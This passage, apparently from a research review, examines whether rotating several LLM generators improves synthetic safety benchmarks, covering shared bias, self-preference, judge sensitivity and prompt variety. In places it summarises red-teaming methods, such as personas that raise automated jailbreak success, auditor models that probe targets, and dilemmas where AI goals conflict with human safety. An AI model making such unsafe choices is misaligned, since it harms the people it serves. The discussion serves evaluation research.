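| 4 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.949 |
| 6 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.951 |
| 7 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.955 |

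By this estimate, equal mixing could not raise the correlation above about 0.954, no matter how many similar generators the builder added. A similar calculation gives an r of about 0.35 for commonsense reasoning and 0.5 for language understanding, so the second row of the earlier table is realistic.

These values probably overstate how much bias the generators share. Yuan and colleagues kept the combined test the same size as a single one, so adding generators didn't reduce the chance error from the limited number of questions, and the calculation counts that error as shared bias. The calculation also counts flaws in the human benchmark as shared bias. Leaked questions raise some models' scores on the benchmark but not on any generated test, which makes all the generated tests look wrong in the same way. Leakage was most widespread in language understanding, where r was highest.

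Studies of LLM judges have found correlations in the same range and applied the same algebra. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For T judges with average correlation r, the effective number of independent judges is T ÷ [1 + (T − 1)r], which here gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

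Choosing judges from different developers doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that family, prompt style and training seed don't simply explain these errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families wasn't enough to make judges' errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. Judges score replies rather than write queries, so these findings are only a guide to what a builder might find among generators.

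Research on software testing comes closer, because there the models write the tests. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied test cases that check whether a program works. They calculate that if each case catches a given bug with probability p and the cases have a correlation of r, even an unlimited number of cases would catch it with a probability of only about 1 − (1 − p)^(1/r). With p = 0.3 and r = 0.2, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In their experiments, detection leveled off below 100% as they added randomly generated cases.

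Ma and colleagues also found that test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed many bugs in programs written by people. People's errors varied widely, unlike the models' errors, which resembled one another. The suites detected more bugs when the generator was given correct and incorrect human solutions. If a builder's generators all miss the same cases, a few real incident reports may help more than another generator.

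One bias that generators can share depends on their ability. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers as the answer key, weaker models scored too high because they shared some of the key's wrong answers, and stronger models scored too low because some of their correct answers were marked wrong. Mixing three generators of similar ability may therefore still make a target that is better than all of them look worse than it is.

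### When agreement rewards a shared bias

*SILENCER*'s weighting can make a shared bias worse, because it treats the pool's majority view as the truth. Suppose three equally good models, A1, A2 and B, each write a test. A1 and A2 belong to the same family, and both of their tests favour A1 and A2. B's test favours B. The numbers are invented relative performances, and the correct value for every model is 1.00.

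| Test | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by A1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Written by A2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Written by B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Equal mix | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Weighted mix | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

The equal mix puts the A models slightly ahead. Both of their tests have a correlation of 1 with that ranking, while B's test has a correlation of −1. The update replaces the −1 with zero, which almost removes B's test from the mix. The A models' lead over B then triples, from 0.05 to 0.15.

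In this example the final weights depend on the starting weights, which contradicts the proof Yuan and colleagues offer that the procedure reaches the same weights from any starting point. If B's test starts with 80% of the weight, it agrees with the weighted average and the A models' tests don't, so B's test ends up with almost all the weight. The procedure actually starts from equal weights, so the larger family's tests end up with most of the weight instead.

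In *SILENCER*'s experiments, weighting improved the correlation with the human benchmark on all three tasks, so agreement with the pool was a useful guide there. Relying on it is riskier when one family supplies most of the generators or when a builder wants unusual queries. A generator that writes a query about the bathroom heater may rank the targets differently from the others because the query exposes a real weakness, and the weighting would then give that generator less weight.

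Better formulas for combining votes are unlikely to remove the problem. Kohli tried established methods, some of which give more weight to more accurate judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

### What one careful generator can do

BenchMaker seems to challenge the need for mixing, because Yuan and colleagues used only GPT-4o mini as the generator and still reached the 0.969 correlation with MMLU-Pro on language understanding. The first version of their paper, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, reported a similar 0.967 across 12 targets. But *SILENCER*, from the same group, reports a correlation of only 0.682 for BenchMaker on language understanding, and only 0.834 for its own weighted mixture.

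BenchMaker starts from a description of what the test should measure and puts a single generator through several checks. The generator:

1. draws a random combination of attributes, such as topic;
2. reads some of the hardest questions so far and tries to write a harder one, checking each step as it goes;
3. writes five candidates and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from those examples;
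4. answers the question several times, and if its most common answer differs from the key, compares the two lines of reasoning and chooses between them.

In mathematics, asking GPT-4o mini directly for questions gave a correlation of 0.654 with the human benchmark. The full method, with these checks, gave 0.931 and raised the cost per question from $0.002 to $0.005. On a creative writing test, which has no answer key and relies on a model as judge, the correlation was 0.972.

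Test length is probably the biggest of several differences between the two papers that help to explain *SILENCER*'s lower figures. BenchMaker normally writes 500 questions per subtask, while *SILENCER* used 50 because it had so many generators to run. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of BenchMaker, the correlation rose from 0.898 with 125 questions to 0.940 with 250, 0.961 with 375 and 0.969 with 500. When these figures are converted to error variances, as above, the error is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of questions. Extrapolating to 50 questions gives a correlation of about 0.78, which would account for nearly two-thirds of the gap. A short test can also be expected to do worse because BenchMaker's questions get harder as it goes along, so a test that stops at 50 never reaches the hardest ones.

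The target models also differ. BenchMaker's 21 targets range from small, old models such as Vicuna-7B and phi-2 to DeepSeek-V3, while most of *SILENCER*'s 16 are fairly strong. A wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to achieve. If a test's errors are half as large as the spread of true scores, its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores. If the spread doubles and the errors stay the same, the correlation rises to 0.97.

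Leakage probably lowers *SILENCER*'s figures further. None of the four models that showed signs of leakage in language understanding is among BenchMaker's 21 targets.

*SILENCER* averages over seven generators, some of which perform worse than GPT-4o mini. BenchMaker's own correlation in mathematics fell from 0.931 with GPT-4o mini to 0.884 with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The 0.969 therefore doesn't show that one generator is better than a mixture. It also doesn't measure self-bias, because GPT-4o mini wasn't one of the 21 targets. Even if it had been, the correlation would hardly have changed. Suppose the targets' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the test scores are exact except that the model that wrote the test gets 7 points too many. The correlation would still be about 0.997, although 7 points could move that model up several places.

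Yuan and colleagues also argue that randomly wrong answer keys don't affect which of two targets scores higher. Their proof assumes that both targets match the wrong keys equally often, which is unlikely when one of them wrote the keys. If 10% of the keys are wrong, and the generator matches 60% of those while its rival matches 20%, the generator gains 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20), or 4 percentage points, over its rival. One careful generator may be enough to rank other models of very different ability, but if the generator is also a target, it should be scored on queries from another source.

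## Does changing the wording add more variety than changing the model?

It can, if the new wording changes what the generator has to write about. In the closest direct comparison, on software tests, switching prompts had a larger effect than switching models on which failures the tests exposed. But paraphrasing a prompt adds little variety, and some instructions make text look more varied while hardly changing its ideas. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on safety queries.

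### What each kind of change can do

The table shows several ways to change a prompt that asks for queries about unsafe electrical repairs, and what each is likely to affect.

| Change | Example | Likely effect on the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Write" becomes "compose" | Very little |
| Format rule | At most 20 words | Length and sentence structure |
| Sample query | A message about a tripping breaker | New queries resemble the sample |
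| Persona | A landlord in a hurry | Tone and vocabulary, sometimes the situation |
| Attributes | Bathroom, portable heater, rented flat | The situation |
| Taxonomy | Overload, damp, damaged cable | The type of hazard |
| Procedure | List twenty hazards before writing | How far the generator gets past its first idea |

### Splitting the variation

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in models' output comes from the model, the prompt and chance. They gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times on each model. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5.

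| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats of the same request | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt affected originality almost as much as the model did. But the size of its effect depends on which prompts the researchers chose, and would have been close to zero if all ten had been paraphrases. Four of the ten made only minor changes, such as a paraphrase or spelling mistakes, and scored about the same as the original. A prompt with a worked example and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning didn't help significantly either. The gains came from telling the model to think across fields such as art and survival, to avoid obvious uses, or to act as the most creative person on the planet.

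A minor wording change can even reduce variety. One prompt banned titles and colons, which kept some models from using their usual formats. The share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points, and more than 100 exact duplicates of common ideas appeared.

A prompt could increase originality without widening coverage, by leading every model to the same unusual idea. The study also used only one object. It is better evidence that paraphrases have little effect than that stronger prompts widen coverage. Jiang and colleagues likewise found in *Artificial Hivemind* that answers to paraphrases of an open-ended request could still contain identical phrases.

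The pairings matter because models differ more under some prompts than others. In Haase and colleagues' results, the variance between models' average originality scores was 0.037 under the original prompt and 0.112 under the creative persona. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, also found that models' answers were further apart when the prompt asked for "wild ideas" instead of "ideas". A second generator may therefore add more variety under one prompt than under another.

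### The closest direct comparison

Tigulla and Vieira (2026), in *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications*, compared prompts and models on tests that send faulty input to a program to see whether it fails. Three open-weight models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, wrote tests for two demonstration online shops, TeaStore and the OpenTelemetry Astronomy Shop (OTel). Each model worked under seven prompts:

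- **ZeroShot** gave only a description of the program's interface.
- **Structured** gave a table of the exact faults to test.
- **FewShot** gave three or four working tests as examples.
- **Chain-of-Thought** asked for step-by-step reasoning.
- **Self-Refine** asked for a draft, a critique and a rewrite.
- **Guided** gave a taxonomy of faulty inputs, such as empty or negative values.
- **GuidedFewShot** gave the taxonomy with examples.

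Of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and shop, 38 produced valid runs, with 663 tests in total. Tigulla and Vieira defined a failure type as a particular fault in a particular input that caused a server error. They found nine types in TeaStore and 14 in OTel.

They compared runs using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of failure types that both runs found divided by the number that at least one of them found:

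> J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If one run finds failures 1, 2 and 3 and another finds 3 and 4, they share one of the four distinct failures, so J is 0.25. J ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

| Average similarity | TeaStore | OTel |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different prompts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.34 | 0.36 |

On both shops, changing the prompt therefore produced less overlap than changing the model. However, the seven prompts differ in substance, so this result is not evidence about the effect of paraphrasing.

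Much of the TeaStore gap also comes from a few unusual runs. Under the Structured prompt, every model found the same failures, giving a similarity of 1.00. Without that prompt, the average similarity between models falls from 0.34 to about 0.21. On OTel, where the largest model's Structured run crashed, the average falls only to about 0.32.

Runs that found no failures distort the comparison in the other direction. Such a run has a similarity of 0 with any run that found some, so a useless set of tests counts as completely different. The 32-billion-parameter code model found no TeaStore failures under two of its seven prompts. Under Self-Refine, for example, its tests never checked for a server error. Those two runs appear in 11 of the model's 21 prompt pairs. Leaving them out as well gives an average similarity of about 0.19 between prompts and 0.26 between models, so changing the prompt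 still adds more variety, but not twice as much.

### Every known failure, with three prompts

The code model found all 14 OTel failure types with three prompts. The Structured prompt found seven, GuidedFewShot added five and ZeroShot added the last two. The best group of models using a single prompt found nine, or 64%.

This comparison favours the prompts, because Tigulla and Vieira picked the three prompts after seeing the results. The valid OTel runs give 65 ways to choose one model and three of its prompts, but only seven ways to choose one prompt and combine the models that used it. On TeaStore, the three models together found eight of the nine failure types with the FewShot prompt, and no single model found more than that, even with all six or seven of its valid prompts.

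"All 14" also refers only to a list that Tigulla and Vieira compiled from failures the runs had exposed. They left off one further failure, which a run triggered with a cart quantity too large for the program to store. Two services that checkout relies on were also returning errors whatever the input, so the faulty input may not have caused the ten OTel failure types at checkout. Tigulla and Vieira classified these by the fault each test was meant to introduce, so the result is better evidence of varied tests than of varied crashes, although varied tests are what matter for rotation.

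Each combination ran only once, so some differences between prompts may be chance. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones might respond differently. Above all, a faulty web request is much simpler than a message from a user with a dangerous plan.

### How much the prompt should prescribe

The Structured prompt specified too much. It exposed only two of TeaStore's nine failure types, and adding models didn't help because each one turned the same table into code. Similarly, a builder who specifies the breaker, the kettle and the toaster will get much the same query from any generator.

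The least detailed prompt, ZeroShot, found failures that more directed ones missed. On OTel, only ZeroShot runs tried to check out with an empty cart. Tigulla and Vieira suggest that the other prompts focused the models on individual fields rather than the order of a customer's actions. Similarly, a safety prompt that lists electrical faults could fail to produce a query from a user about to restore power while someone else is still working on the wiring. It makes sense to keep at least one open-ended prompt in the rotation.

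The taxonomy worked better with examples. One rule was to replace a value with "null", which all three models did by sending an empty value. None left the field out until they were given an example. Adding examples raised the number of failure types the three models together found from four to six on TeaStore and from seven to nine on OTel.

A safety prompt can be ambiguous in the same way. Given an instruction that the user should leave out the wire's size, a generator might write "I don't know what size the wire is", which alerts the target to the problem. The builder may have wanted a message that never mentions the wire. One example of each would make the difference clear.

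### Attributes change the situation

*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttrPrompt, which fills each prompt with a random combination of attributes. A simple prompt asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a news article on a given topic, while AttrPrompt also specified a subtopic, length, style and location. With the simple prompt, a classifier placed 68% of the articles in North America and 0.69% in Africa. AttrPrompt spread the articles much more evenly across regions, because a prompt that names Africa usually produces an article about Africa.

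The table gives the average similarity between texts on the same topic, where a lower figure means more variety.

| Type of text | Simple prompt | AttrPrompt | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.568 | 0.474 | 0.358 |
| Product reviews | 0.620 | 0.483 | 0.251 |
| Reddit posts | 0.818 | 0.474 | 0.261 |
| Technical questions | 0.804 | 0.375 | 0.196 |

Attributes helped in every case but didn't match the variety of human writing. They also changed the subject matter of the news articles more than the language. The vocabulary grew only from 20,600 words to 21,400, compared with 70,800 in the human articles.

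The average similarity between news articles on *different* topics rose from 0.101 to 0.159, possibly because every topic used the same short lists of locations and styles. In a safety test, giving all 50 risk categories the same five users and four settings could make the categories resemble one another. Yu and colleagues used separate subtopics for each news topic, and a builder could likewise use separate hazards for each risk category.

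Classifiers trained on the simple prompt's data were 75.5% accurate on real news articles, compared with 81.3% for those trained on AttrPrompt's data. Holding one attribute constant usually made the classifier worse. Fixing every attribute at the value that worked best on its own was also clearly worse than choosing values at random, so the benefit came from the variation rather than from a particular good setting.

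This work used an old model and produced training data, not test queries. The mechanism should still apply, and it fits Soleimani's finding that most of the range in GPT-5.6-luna's economic crises came from the templates. But attributes can cover only what is on the list, and for AttrPrompt, a model proposed the list and people narrowed it down. Attributes don't remove self-bias either. In *SILENCER*, self-bias was larger with AttrPrompt than with BenchMaker.

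### Personas change the voice more reliably than the content

A persona leaves more for the generator to decide. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which uses personas to write adversarial prompts, describes a persona as a compressed description from which the model infers a tone, vocabulary and motivation. A new persona could lead to a new situation if it changes the motivation, but not if it changes only the tone.

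*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested whether personas make text more varied. It first compared two sets of requests that models wrote for invented personas with two sets that people wrote. The persona-based requests were less varied on all five measures. The comparison included no requests from the same models without personas, so it doesn't show that personas failed to help.

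They then had models answer 100 creative-writing requests with no persona, a short persona such as "a PR manager", or a detailed one that added the manager's specialism. The table gives the *compression ratio*, which measures how much the text shrinks when repetition is removed, so lower figures mean less repetition.

| Instructions | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.36 | 2.77 |
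| Short persona | 2.30 | 2.71 |
| Detailed persona | 2.27 | 2.71 |
| No persona, but a length limit | 2.29 | 2.57 |

Personas reduced repetition slightly, and adding detail to them made almost no difference. Limiting the length reduced repetition about as much for DeepSeek and more for Llama, perhaps partly because measures of repetition are sensitive to length.

Changing the persona often left the content the same. When Kambhatla and colleagues asked Llama for day trips near San Francisco, it recommended Palm Springs, which is several hundred miles away, whether it had no persona, the persona of a PR manager or that of a PR manager for influencers. The persona changed only the sales pitch. They also found that the short and detailed personas gave answers more similar to each other when the request was longer, and concluded that detailed instructions override the persona. That is a problem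 for safety tests, because their generation prompts are often long.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, report much larger gains. They compared one neutral prompt with a mixture of 32 personality profiles, covering every combination of five two-way traits. Their measure compares the variety of a model's answers with that of people doing the same task:

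> diversity ratio = (1 − average similarity of the model's answers) ÷ (1 − average similarity of people's answers)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. GPT-5.4's phone slogans had an average similarity of about 0.926, compared with 0.596 for people's, so its ratio was (1 − 0.926) ÷ (1 − 0.596), or about 0.18. The table shows each ratio with the neutral prompt and then with the persona mixture.

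| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for everyday objects | 0.526 → 0.507 | 0.309 → 0.739 | 0.645 → 0.766 |
| Phone slogans | 0.179 → 0.927 | 0.673 → 0.960 | 0.660 → 0.926 |
| Short stories | 0.372 → 0.616 | 0.486 → 0.699 | 0.446 → 0.724 |

The mixture increased variety in eight of the nine cases. The exception was GPT-5.4's uses for objects, where variety fell slightly, possibly by chance. Azad and Baten told the models to let the personality influence the creative choice itself, not just the style, which *AIR-BENCH Live* did not do.

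These gains don't show that personas add more variety than extra models, because Azad and Baten never pooled answers from different models. The table also doesn't show how much of the gain came from new ideas, since the measure compares embeddings, which also vary with style.

In safety testing, personas seem to help more with finding weaknesses than with adding variety. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, 2025) reports that adding personas to an automated attack method raised its success rate by up to 144.1% while maintaining prompt diversity.

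### Asking for several queries at once

A builder can also ask for a whole list of queries in one request, which keeps the earlier queries in the generator's context as it writes each new one. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that this consistently made generated data more varied and more useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for as many different answers as possible produced more variety than the other prompts tested, although answers later in the list tended to be worse. So a builder who asks for twenty electrical hazards should check the last few most carefully.

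The second paper also trained a program to choose the best model for each question. The program increased variety under the prompt it was trained on, but its choices didn't carry over to other prompts. A builder who picks generators for their variety should therefore compare them using the prompts that the benchmark will use.

### New language or new ideas

Language can become much more varied with little sign of new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave their 15 models five rewordings of the plain request for a metaphor, covering time and 11 other topics. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, and another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The researchers measured the spread of the answers' embeddings by their *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The poet prompt raised the effective rank of all the models' answers together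 from 43.7 to 120.2.

Rewording the prompt barely changed the number of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the main idea in each answer, then calculated an *effective number of ideas*, which would be 4 if four ideas were equally common. It was 3.34 with the plain request and 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among answers the model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and these may include some new ideas.

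*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) selects prompts by how much they change a model's output, but warns that irrelevant or incoherent answers also look different.

The best-supported changes therefore name different situations or make the generator produce a longer list. A taxonomy also helps if it includes examples and leaves the generator some freedom. Personas are a weaker choice unless the prompt tells the generator to change the situation to suit the persona. Paraphrases and general requests to be creative are most likely to produce queries that only look varied.

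In the 600-query design, three paraphrased prompts would probably cover little more than one prompt used three times. Three prompts about different rooms, users and kinds of mistake might well add more situations than a fifth generator would. They wouldn't make the ranking fairer, though, because each generator's share of the queries would stay the same.

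## Has rotation been shown to improve safety evaluations?

Rotation has not yet been shown to improve safety evaluations. No published safety benchmark seems to have compared one generator with several well enough to settle the question. Several benchmarks have swapped one generator for another, and scores usually moved by a few points, enough to reorder targets with similar scores. The best evidence that several models find more problems than one comes from a study of software bugs, not safety queries.

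### What a fair test would need

A fair test would change only the number of generators. In the 600-query design, each of the four models would write a full set of 600 queries, covering the same 50 risk categories and using the same three generation prompts. A mixed set would then take 150 queries from each model's set. Every set would go through the same filter, and one judge would score all the replies with the same instructions. Some of the targets should have no known tie to any generator.

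The 2,400 queries would cost $12 at half a cent each, although every target would have to answer all of them. The mixed set reuses existing queries, so the builder could draw it many times to see how much the results vary by chance.

The builder would compare the mixed set with each single-generator set on three measures:

- **Distinct failures.** Ten bad replies about oversized breakers count as one kind of failure.
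- **Stable rankings.** The targets should keep their order when the builder draws a new set in the same way.
- **Agreement with people.** Scores should match those on queries about the same risks that people wrote, ideally real users.

Showing that rotation makes queries look more varied does not establish that it exposes more failures, and exposing more failures may not make the scores more trustworthy. *SafeDialBench*, for example, gained a slightly richer vocabulary from mixing generators, which is evidence only of variety.

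### Swapping one generator for another

In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) ran a small but informative swap using multiple-choice dilemmas from PacifAIst, a benchmark about conflicts between an AI system's goals and human safety. A generator added a short update to each dilemma that made the originally safe choice harmful. For instance, waiting for instructions is usually safe, but not while a malicious program is encrypting a company's files.

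Their *brittle safety rate* is the share of initially correct answers that a target kept after the update, so lower is better. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the updates for the main study, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote alternative updates for 51 of the dilemmas. The paper doesn't include the calculation in the last column below.

| Target | Gemini 3 Flash's updates | GPT-5.4 mini's updates | Both sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
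| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.8% | 24.4% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 26.7% | 21.1% |

Claude had by far the highest rate with either generator, but the order of the other three models changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from best to third when a model from another developer wrote the updates. Choi and Kwon see this as a possible sign of mild bias towards the generator's own family.

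The evidence for that bias is weak. Gemini's 11.1-point change amounts to five dilemmas out of 45, and none of the four changes is statistically significant. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit the pattern, because it did slightly worse on the updates that a related model wrote.

Gemini and Grok tie exactly when the two sets are pooled. Rotation would have reduced whatever advantage Gemini had, but without human-written updates, nobody can tell whether a tie is more accurate than either ranking. The generators also wrote only a few sentences of each dilemma, and they might have had more influence if they had written the whole situation.

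Other generator swaps provide less evidence about rankings. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests whether models refuse harmful requests that they have to piece together from a long text. Rebuilding the test with a second generator changed one target's results by 3.4 points on average, and the target still became less safe as the text grew longer. This supports the trend, but results for one target can't show whether rankings would change. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark, tested eight targets on only 17 scenarios from a second generator. Each scenario is worth almost six points on each question, so only a large effect would have been noticeable.

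The strongest evidence about rankings comes from computer security. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write specifications for small web services and programs that attack them. The target models write the services, and a service passes if it works and withstands the attacks. The researchers built 40 scenarios this way and another 40 with an entirely different set of models. The two versions ranked the targets almost identically, with a correlation above 0.9, and the models that helped build a version had no systematic advantage on it.

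This result suggests that one generator can be enough when running a program shows whether a target has failed. It is weaker evidence that one is enough for safety conversations, where a judge has to decide. The high correlation may also be partly due to the wide range of targets, from a small Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### More failures for the same effort

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) made the equal-budget comparison that safety benchmarks lack in *HoF-Bench*, though for finding bugs rather than writing queries. They gave ten inexpensive models source code containing 95 publicly documented security flaws. Each model searched the code four times, and a judge credited a report only if it matched a documented flaw in both cause and effect.

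The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 flaws in its four searches. One search by each of the four leading models found 68 on average, only three more. That was about eight more than the average for the four leading models working alone, which is the better comparison for a builder who doesn't know in advance which model is best. Simecek and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they already knew which four models had done best when they made it.

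The same experiment shows how large a shared gap can be. When the models also received a short briefing on the code, 11 of the 95 flaws were still missed by all ten models, even with four searches each. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.03. Nine of the 11 were in C code, where all the models did comparatively badly. AI tools had discovered all 95 flaws, so the benchmark excludes flaws such tools can't find, and the true gap is probably larger.

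### Why variety and difficulty are not enough

Embeddings can make a set of queries look more varied than it is. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), which trains models to write attacks, warns that spreading out the embeddings doesn't necessarily produce different attack styles or risk categories. A landlord's query about an oversized breaker may lie far from a student's in embedding space, but both test the same hazard.

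Variety also does not guarantee more failures. *OpenRT* (2026) compared many methods of attacking models and found that some repetitive methods worked very often, while some varied ones seldom did.

Exposing more failures can even make a ranking less useful. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) tested 14 target models on multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. People wrote 300 of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 wrote 300 each. The targets failed far more often on the model-written questions, and the failure rate depended heavily on which model had written them. On the hardest set, most targets came close to failing every question, while the human-written questions separated the targets clearly. Pooling the three generated sets would have exposed plenty of failures but blurred many of the differences between targets.

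Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, found a similar problem in conversations. They used an *auditor*, a model that plays the user and probes the target over several turns, with eight Norwegian-language scenarios on safety and law. With GPT-5 as the auditor, even the safe targets scored so low that the differences between targets collapsed. A weak auditor reveals nothing because it puts too little pressure on the targets.

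They also estimated how much each part of the test affected the scores. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the target's identity had an effect of 0.52, the auditor's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25. These figures can add up to more than 1 because each is calculated with the effects of the other two factors set aside. The auditors in this analysis were all Qwen models of different sizes, so the result shows that an auditor's strength matters but doesn't show whether its model family does. A builder who rotates generators should check that each generator's queries still separate the targets.

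For weaker target models, difficult queries may measure comprehension instead of safety. A model that answers the breaker question with gibberish, for example, hasn't given dangerous advice, but it hasn't shown good judgement either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) ran 26 small models on five established test suites. Complex prompts tended to draw replies that the judge could call neither safe nor harmful, and the rankings depended on how the researchers counted those replies.

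### What people write that models leave out

Comparing generated text with human writing can reveal gaps that all the generators share, which comparing generators with one another won't. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests, CondaQA (on the meaning of negation) and DROP (on reasoning with quantities). They kept only valid items and collected new answers from people. The table shows accuracy on the CondaQA questions.

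| Target | Human-written | Model-written | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 81.4% | +0.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 79.7% | +3.0 |
| o3-mini | 72.4% | 83.1% | +10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% | 76.3% | +5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 84.1% | +14.3 |

The model-written test was easier for every target, and GPT-4o went from last place to first. A stricter measure counts a question only if the target answers it correctly for all four versions of a passage. On that measure, all three OpenAI models did better on the model-written test, while Llama fell from 51.2% to 36.4% and from first place to last. An advantage for the generator's family would produce this pattern, but the percentages imply only about 44 questions in each test. On DROP, all five targets scored higher on the model-written test, and their ranking did not change.

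When 16 language researchers compared the two kinds of material without knowing which was which, they often preferred the model-written items because these followed the guidelines more closely. Their preferences didn't reveal the difference in difficulty. Gill and colleagues used one generator, so their results don't show whether a mixture of generators would have come closer to the human tests.

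Model-written tests can also be stricter than human ones. In 28 scenarios that already had expert-written attacks, the model-written attacks from von Arx and colleagues flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure. A manual audit of the 71 new attacks found only one unsound. But the new attacks missed 164 programs that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text. In most of the missed cases, the pipeline had considered the right attack and then discarded it while refining its tests, a problem that adding more generators wouldn't fix.

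Two studies of simulated users suggest that models also share habits in conversation. Both used τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Some of the rise from 0% to 30.8% would probably appear in a rerun with the same simulator, because five failures in a row can be bad luck. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain by chance.

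The average gap between simulated and real success rates was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. It scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success with it matched those of real customers. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Rotating among simulators would not correct a flaw they all share, such as being too cooperative.

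These figures don't measure how realistic single test queries are, because a simulated customer has to react over many turns. Some of the same habits could still appear in test queries. The invented homeowner in the first example neatly supplies the kettle, the toaster and the brother-in-law's advice, while a real one might just type "breaker keeps going, bigger one ok?"

### The judge's instructions can matter more

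Even with better queries, the judge can produce an unreliable failure rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six target models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm but differed in wording, in whether they gave the judge an expert role, and in whether they told it to assess each claim separately.

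DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for the same replies. Rewording the instructions alone, with the role and structure held constant, moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. By comparison, the largest shift from changing the generator in Choi and Kwon's experiment was 11.1 points. Zhang had no human labels to determine which version of the instructions was right.

The average harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points for requests involving copyright and by 5.4 points or less in every other category. The order of the targets was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between versions, although some adjacent targets swapped places. Changing the judge's instructions may therefore distort a published failure rate more than it distorts a ranking.

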